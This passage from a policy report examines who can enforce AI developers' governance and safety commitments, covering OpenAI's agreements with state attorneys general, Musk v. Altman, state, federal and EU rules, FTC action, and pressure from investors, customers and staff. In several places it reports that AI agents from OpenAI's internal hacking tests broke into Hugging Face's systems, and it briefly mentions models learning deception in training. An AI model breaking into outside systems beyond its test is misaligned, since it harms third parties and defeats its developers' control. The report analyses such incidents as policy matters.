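| Notice | The nonprofit tells the attorneys general 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares | They have no veto |

The notice period is useful because it gives an attorney general three weeks to go to court before a change takes effect. California can hire experts to review such a deal at the Foundation's expense. Senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. But the agreement sets no fine for a breach, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI owed.

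The term on the Charter gives some legal support to OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI. An attorney general could argue that OpenAI cannot follow the Charter's principles while ignoring the Charter's best-known promise. Nobody has tried this argument in court, and the promise's loose wording would make it hard to win a case this way.

Dorff and Whitmer warned in June 2025 that attorneys general might be commanding a nonprofit "that lacks the power to execute their judgment". The committee's right of approval partly addresses this concern. But Dorff and Whitmer also wanted the mission to come first in every decision, and OpenAI agreed to this only for safety and security. Its directors can still put profit first when they set prices or decide which customers get scarce computing power. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected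 the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Other experts and campaigners told the outlet that the for-profit company could end up in charge in practice.

### How OpenAI has kept the agreements

The most detailed public check comes from critics of the restructuring. In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. The review's five authors, including Whitmer, work for the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

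| Verdict | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Too early to judge | 2 |

Even these critics did not identify a definite breach, but "presumed compliant" mostly means that they had seen no sign of one and could not check.

One of the three potential failures concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to the company's hacking tests, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face. The advice was a serious misjudgement, but it would be hard to prove that it broke the agreement. The rule covers directors, and nobody has shown that they knew what staff had found. It also forbids them only to weigh stockholders'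 financial interests, so a mistake alone would not break it. Bonta would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted as they did.

The other two potential failures are that the nonprofit lacks the resources to oversee the company and that the PBC's directors are not independent. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help with oversight, and the members of its safety committee are part-time. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, testified in May that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit's committee the final say on releases.

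But the committee has used its power. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted. This is the best public evidence that the Foundation does more than give away money. Outsiders don't know the reasons for the delays or how long they lasted, so they can't tell whether the delays cost OpenAI much.

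The annual report should be easier to check. The first one was due under the agreements around the end of October 2026, a year earlier than Delaware's statute alone would have required. OpenAI is not known to have published one. If it has missed the deadline, Bonta could prove that breach without inside information.

### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) was published in October, a year after the agreements. It seems to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, because it claims authorship of a May 2026 letter to Bonta that matches one the coalition sent. The coalition is not a neutral examiner. Its letter asked Bonta to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed, according to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group.

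The report card concludes that, on control, OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". The Foundation had to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, several weeks before the deadline. The other nine of its 11 directors sit on both boards, including two bank and finance executives who joined in July. This criticism is fair, but it applies as much to the attorneys general, who accepted so much overlap when they made the deal. California's text also calls for "one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which could be read to exclude a newcomer like Christiano. The report card does not press this point, and Delaware's wording clearly allows him.

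The report card is harsher on safety but less accurate. It criticises OpenAI for removing safety from its mission, but OpenAI made that change in a tax return, and Not For Private Gain found that the legal mission had stayed the same since the restructuring. The report card also counts four dissolved safety teams, including one that OpenAI denies disbanding.

Its most serious allegation is self-dealing, in which insiders use an organisation to enrich themselves. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Whether the Cerebras contract was improper depends on its terms and on whether the three disclosed their shares and stayed out of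 the decision. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to investigate the contract.

Neither OpenAI nor either attorney general is known to have replied to the report card.

### Musk v. Altman

Much of what outsiders know about Altman's investments and the safety committee comes from a lawsuit that failed. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that his donations and his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for a charitable purpose. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken that trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a for-profit business, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. Donors can rarely hold a charity to its duties in court, so Musk's case depended on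 showing that his gifts had come with such a duty.

Musk sought about $150 billion, which would have gone to charity, and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman off the board.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

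The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so the relevant harm had to have occurred after August 2021. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) sets out the two sides' timelines:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk's direct donations stop |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates its for-profit company |
| August 2021 | Cut-off for the charitable trust claim |
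| January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion; by Musk's account, this deal removed the profit caps and completed the breach |
| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

OpenAI relied on the first two events, while Musk relied on Microsoft's investment. The judge had twice refused to end the case before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts. After the verdict, she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

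The jury answered only the questions about timing, so the court did not decide whether a charitable trust ever existed, whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, or how far a charity can go in building a business. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the verdict when he called it substantive and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was right that there was no finding on the alleged breach, but this does not mean Musk would have won.

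The ruling shows why a time limit works poorly when a company abandons its mission gradually. In 2019 OpenAI's new company had capped profits and a nonprofit in charge, so a donor who sued then would have looked alarmist. By the time the change was unmistakable, the deadline had passed. It is fair that a company should know a donor won't challenge its structure many years and billions of dollars later, but the time limit favours donors who sue over the first small step.

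Musk promised to appeal. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims, because the rest of the case would normally have to finish first. Mondaq's Chinese-language commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, published some time after 10 August, reported that she had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The rest of the case, mostly about competition law, was continuing alongside mediation. xAI has taken a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI to the federal appeals court for the region (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

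### Who has both the reason and the power

Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate law, used an earlier version of Musk's lawsuit to ask who could make an AI developer keep to a social purpose. His argument, in an article for the website ProMarket, runs roughly as follows:

1. In an ordinary company, investors push the board towards profit and nobody can hold it to its social promises.
2. Shielding the board from investors removes some of this pressure, but then nobody can stop the board itself from straying.
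3. A contract cannot solve the problem. It could forbid certain deals, but it could not settle in advance when to dismiss a chief executive or how to balance safety and business in every situation.
4. Much therefore depends on the directors' character, which outsiders can hardly judge.
5. Usually only attorneys general can enforce the duties of a charity's directors, and they are too busy and short of staff to do it.
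6. So a developer that wants the public to trust its mission must give outsiders information, legal powers and a strong incentive to use them.

The attorneys general have done better than Tallarita expected. They spent more than a year on OpenAI's restructuring and preserved the nonprofit's control. But the restructuring was a single large transaction that needed their cooperation, and dozens of organisations were pressing them to act. Watching hundreds of smaller decisions each year is harder. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said in November that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about security incidents. OpenAI had agreed a year earlier to give the office timely information about its operations.

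An attorney general also has mixed incentives. California's 2025 agreement emphasises the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state and its promise to keep its headquarters there. By 2026, investment in AI companies had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, on 16 November, over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

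Bonta's choice of claims supports Tallarita's doubts about enforcing a mission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that Bonta's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither depends on OpenAI's charitable purpose. Although he named the Foundation as a defendant, he could have brought similar claims against a developer that had never promised to benefit anyone. It may be easier to prove that a company misled or endangered the public than that its directors considered the wrong things.

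Musk was close to the kind of outsider Tallarita had in mind. He had a strong motive and enough money for a long trial, and his lawsuit forced OpenAI's leaders to testify under oath. Their testimony provided information missing from the agreements and the company's own publications. But he also owned a competitor, xAI, and a rival's interests only sometimes match the public's. He could settle the case for something that helped xAI and leave the question of OpenAI's mission unanswered.

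| Possible enforcer | Reason to act | Power under company and charity law |
|---|---|---|
| PBC shareholders | Usually weak, since caution may lower their returns | Can sue above the minimum holding, but directors have wide discretion |
| Attorneys general | A public duty, with many others competing for their time | Strong over a charity, but none over the mission of a PBC without one |
| Donors | Strong if they feel deceived | Usually none |
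| Rivals | Strong but self-interested | None as rivals |
| Campaigners | Strong | Can petition, or buy $2 million of shares in a listed PBC |
| People whom the AI endangers | Strongest | None |

Tallarita also wanted developers to disclose as much about their ownership, pay and contracts as listed companies do. Anthropic's listing supports his view, since its prospectus revealed the founders' special share and their power to overrule the Trust. A listing gives more people the right to sue and more information to use in court, but it does not give them stronger grounds for suing.

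He concedes that it may be impossible to design good incentives for outsiders. A developer could experiment with a contract that gave an independent watchdog access to safety records, the right to sue, and a fixed budget whether or not it won. If the developer paid only for victories, the watchdog would have a reason to hunt for technical breaches. The contract would also have to prevent the developer from cancelling it, because a board that wanted to abandon its mission would probably get rid of the watchdog first.

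## Enforcement by governments, investors, customers and staff

Governments can fine a company, block a product or order work to stop, and no other enforcer has sanctions as strong. They can also reach developers that never promised to benefit anyone, and a company's board cannot repeal a law the way it can dismiss a watchdog it hired. But governments also want economic growth, military advantage and votes, so they are not always eager to use their powers.

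### Regulating the company or the model

Lawmakers first have to decide what to regulate, which could be every model above a certain size, particular uses of AI such as hiring, or the companies developing the most advanced models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the companies.

Some critics of compute thresholds think the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released around the same time, was almost certainly below that threshold, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Models of its type improve when they spend longer on each question, and a threshold based on training does not measure this. Lawmakers would also have to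 decide whether failed training runs count towards the threshold, and companies would favour whichever answer kept them under it. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Rules on models would miss dangers that do not come from any one model. For example, a thief might steal a research secret, an employee might sabotage the monitoring, or a company might quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such things. Rules on how models are used would miss deception that a model learned in training, because users can hardly detect it and may be its victims.

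Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. American law often regulates banks as whole companies too, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. It approves medicines one at a time, since a pill does not usually change after it leaves the factory. The duties on AI companies could be as light as regular disclosure of dangerous new abilities or as heavy as the constant inspections at nuclear plants. Between these, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, so this approach can enforce criteria about a company's structure as well as its conduct.

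A company could try to avoid Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law by splitting $1.8 billion of research between two subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. If $50 million were enough to build a model that could help make a biological weapon, the law would not cover its developer. They would still regulate the frontier, because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

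*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the case for counting computing power. For a given type of model, the amount used in training is closely related to the model's ability, and regulators can measure it fairly easily. CSET had reservations about relying on this measure alone. A law can use both tests, as California's now does.

### Private certifiers

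Ball doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with AI. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies do most of the supervising:

1. A government commission licenses several certifiers that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may sign up with one of them, which sets safety standards and audits the developer every year.
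3. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models cannot sue the developer for damages.
4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless or deceitful, or if the certifier withdraws its approval.
5. The commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer that used that certifier then loses its protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier. If two companies use the same lax certifier and the first causes a disaster, the second can lose its legal protection too, even if it did nothing wrong. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that careless companies choose.

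Ball compares AI to the telephone. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be equally unreasonable to make an AI developer pay for everything people do with its models. He would keep developers liable for what their own systems do when they escape from a test, so OpenAI could still have faced claims over the Hugging Face break-in.

Victims bear the cost of the protection. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer. Ball suggests a variation that limits full protection to incidents causing less than, say, $500 million of damage. That would restore some of the incentive to prevent disasters, though not for harm so great that the developer could never pay.

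He also accepts that certifiers would need to hire people from the industry, some of whom would own shares in the companies they assessed. He suggests making them sell their shares or limiting how many such people a certifier may employ. But a certifier would still depend on developers that could switch to a competing certifier. And if most leading companies used the same certifier, a government might not dare to revoke its licence, because that would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once.

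According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation that every frontier developer would have to join. Under Ball's scheme, a careless developer could stay out. The organisation's rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal first to a government agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle the industry.

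### State and European rules

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

| Rules | What they require of a company's governance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; explain how the company makes sure that it does; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect staff who report catastrophic dangers | $1 million per violation |
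| New York's RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act | Decide who oversees, manages and checks the most serious risks; give them enough staff and money; do not punish people who raise concerns | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

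SB 53 makes voluntary safety frameworks legally binding, because California's attorney general can sue a large developer that does not follow its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

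The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The European penalty is much more serious. For a company with a yearly turnover of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, 3% would be about $2 billion.

Before the latest bills in Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that no existing law required a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it exactly.

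### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the results.

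The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
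| Basic internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| If possible, a first check on compliance by independent directors | End of January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these commitments easily, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies also choose their own auditors. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting.

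The Accord sets no penalty for a breach. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called it "morally binding", although it has no legal weight. She noted that administration officials had been suspicious of the groups best qualified to do the audits because of their supposed ideological leanings, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An administration with that view may not press a company hard for a thorough audit.

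The government does have informal power. An executive order earlier in 2026 asked developers to give it up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Yet ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. The administration might therefore delay the next model from a company that broke the Accord, but it might also delay one from a careful company that had annoyed the president. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in early access against companies it was in conflict with, which is a reasonable fear after the Pentagon's treatment of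 Anthropic.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the original FRONTIER Act, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, would have replaced state rules on how developers build models for three years. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the current versions:

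| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer, Democrat, with one Republican backer |
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
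| What sets it apart | Least prescriptive | Full licensing system | Liability for a model's unintended actions; limits on how fast abilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would deal most directly with the dangers that developers describe. It would let the government require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. It would also apply before a company's own staff used a model, which matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from models in internal tests. But apart from emergency powers to halt work, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028.

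The bills concern how companies build and test models more than who controls the companies. A developer whose founder holds a permanent majority of the votes could satisfy any of them. The government would, however, gain a power over the release of models that no founder could override.

Developers will try to influence legislation. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A company may honestly believe that a moderate bill has a better chance of passing, but a weak bill also saves it money.

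### When a promise becomes a liability

Governments can sometimes enforce a company's promises without passing a new law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions.

Consumer law works best for specific promises about conduct. Suppose a developer advertises that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and a bank chooses its product for that reason. If the developer skips the test, the advertisement was deceptive. A slogan about benefiting humanity would be much harder to enforce, because nobody could prove it false. Because specific promises carry more legal risk, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to keep them vague. Laws such as SB 53 partly correct this by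 requiring developers to publish a framework.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not yet said whether it had found any violations, according to Keith (2026), *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency also wanted marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what happened. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before Engadget's report.

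For a first offence under its general powers, the FTC usually gets an order to stop the practice rather than a fine. Breaking the order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. This is a slow way to punish a broken promise, but an order could keep a company under supervision for years.

The agency's priorities also depend on politics. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord. According to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*, the FTC proposed a policy in July on deceptive claims about chatbots, and the policy focused on hidden political bias. Ferguson also said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that support new rules while seeking exemptions from competition law. Companies might need such an exemption to slow down together, so the FTC could investigate one developer for agreeing with its rivals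 to be careful while punishing another for breaking a safety promise.

Securities law can make false statements more expensive for a company. If the documents for a share sale contain an important false statement, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's prospectus had falsely described a safety test, and the shares had fallen from the sale price of $83 to $63 when the truth came out, claims on the 980 million shares sold could have reached $19.6 billion. That would deter companies far more than a state fine, but the money would go to shareholders and not to anyone the model had hurt.

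A prospectus also protects the company. Anthropic warns that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public benefit purpose, as NDTV Profit reported, so investors can hardly claim that its caution surprised them. They would also struggle to sue if it fails to achieve that purpose, because it declines to promise that it will. But in 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. A developer could face a similar claim if it warned only that its models "might" break into other companies' systems when they already had.

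### Investors under founder control

Investors can also use their votes, but at Anthropic the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on shareholder proposals as well as in some board elections, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. If a pension fund proposed that the company publish every case in which executives overruled safety staff, the founders could defeat the proposal even if every other shareholder supported it.

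The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association that represents pension funds among others, has long opposed such arrangements. Its *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* (2025) sets out its policy that each share should have one vote and that companies should not use other devices to separate votes from ownership. One such device is the golden share, a single share with special powers. Anthropic's founders' share resembles one. According to Manifest's *CII calls for legislation to enhance transparency of multi-class voting* (2025), the Council also argues that insiders with outsized votes can act as they wish with little risk of losing their jobs, which can harm the wider community.

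DT Next reported that the Council wrote a letter of concern about SpaceX's listing but said it would "wait and see" how Anthropic's structure worked. The Council's director, Glenn Davis, said Anthropic's founders are ultimately "accountable to themselves". This is largely true of shareholder votes, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the board.

Giving each share one vote would make managers more accountable to shareholders, who mostly want profit. But some investors have a reason to want more safety. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in one AI developer and $99 billion in the rest of the economy. A reckless release would raise the developer's value by 10%, a gain of $100 million for the fund, but would carry a 1% chance of halving the value of everything else. The expected loss on the rest is about $495 million, so the fund should vote against the release. A founder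 whose wealth is nearly all in the developer might vote for it.

Investors can also notice a harm before it costs the company money. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted, according to The Straits Times. Meta's settlement of up to $18 billion suggests that other shareholders would have gained if the company had listened. But Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes, so the company did not have to listen.

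Investors who cannot win a vote can refuse to buy shares. The CII Research and Education Fund's *Misalignment Under the Radar* cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies with unequal voting rights, and invest more when those companies adopt equal ones. This raises the cost of founder control, though apparently not enough to deter Anthropic. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told DT Next that investment managers called him constantly before the listing but seldom asked about the company's governance. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a senior partner at the investment firm 1789 Capital, said investors "have to own" the shares.

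### Customers

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which kept two limits on military use, is the clearest case of a customer punishing a developer on non-commercial grounds. The Pentagon could also make its contractors stop using a product, which few other customers could do. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so even the Pentagon could not ruin the company for refusing.

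Some consumers appear to have rewarded Anthropic. Claude reached the top of Apple's US free-app chart within days of the refusal. But the publicity may have attracted people who simply wanted to try it, and downloading a free app takes a supporter almost no effort. No large business customer is known to have left a developer for weakening a promise to pause.

Customers are good at punishing failures that hurt them, such as unreliable answers or leaked records. They have less reason to act when the danger is to someone else, and a bank choosing a model can't easily tell whether its developer might lose control of the next one. Certification could help customers compare developers. Ball thinks a certificate might be worth more to a developer than a fine would cost it, because businesses in regulated industries need suppliers with good reputations. Governments could go further and buy only from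 developers that meet published safety standards, but the Pentagon's example shows that a government can also use its buying power against a safety limit.

### Staff and their shares

Employees can resign, refuse a task or go public. They can see dangers that customers and investors can't, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. A public resignation works mostly by prompting other people to act. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", which added to the pressure on lawmakers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But an employee who resigns gives up any influence inside the company.

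Staff can use open letters to object without resigning, and these letters have worked at least once. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images from military drones, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The project was a small part of Google's business, so the company gave up little revenue by ending it. The victory was temporary, because in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

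DT Next reported that some Anthropic employees were calling for slower training before the November listing. The company announced a delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Its staff may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic has not attributed it to them.

Owning shares gives many employees a financial reason not to enforce non-commercial criteria, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. If an engineer holds $10 million of stock, a safety delay that cuts the company's value by 5% would cost her $500,000. Pledging half of the shares to charity would halve her personal loss, but she might still hesitate to support a delay that would cost the charity $250,000.

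A stock-market listing also makes it easier for employees to leave. Employees of a private company may be rich on paper but unable to sell their shares, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Once they can sell, they can resign over a safety decision without risking all of that wealth. But the employees most worried about safety may leave first, and the company may become less cautious without them.

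### Whether criteria need a sanction

| Enforcer | Criteria it can reach | Sanction | Where its own interest pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and European regulators | Published frameworks, incident reports, treatment of staff | Fines, small in the American states and large in Europe | Towards public safety, but also towards keeping the industry |
| White House | Anything it cares about, through the Accord and early access to models | None in the Accord; informal delays and lost contracts | Towards growth, military strength and political loyalty |
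| FTC and state attorneys general | Specific promises to customers and harmful practices | Orders, lawsuits and some penalties | Towards voters and, at the FTC, the president's priorities |
| Investors | False statements, and structure where they have enough votes | Lawsuits, votes and refusing to buy | Mostly towards profit, unless harm would reach their other investments |
| Customers | Reliability, security and privacy | Taking their business elsewhere | Towards a good product for themselves |
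| Staff | Conduct that outsiders can't see | Resigning, refusing work and going public | Towards safety for some, towards the share price for many |

People at risk who don't buy, own or work on AI depend on one of these groups to act for them. ARI's evidence supports the view that a criterion is worthless unless a group in the table can punish a developer for failing it. ARI found that all three leading developers had retreated from their own safety commitments or worked around them within two years, with no outside standard to stop them.

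A criterion can matter before anyone enforces it. Developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California later made large developers publish and follow them. Lawmakers would have found it harder to require a document that no company had produced. The Accord may develop in the same way, since its signatories agreed that its measures might one day become law. Employees can also use published criteria to decide what to report, and investigators can use them to decide which documents to demand. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use even though the only apparent sanction was for keeping them.

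Criteria with no penalty for breaking them are therefore useful but unreliable, especially when keeping them is expensive and nobody is watching. Imposing a penalty without criteria has dangers too. If the White House holds back a model for reasons it won't state, the developer can't tell what to fix, and the public can't tell whether the government acted to protect them or to retaliate against the developer.
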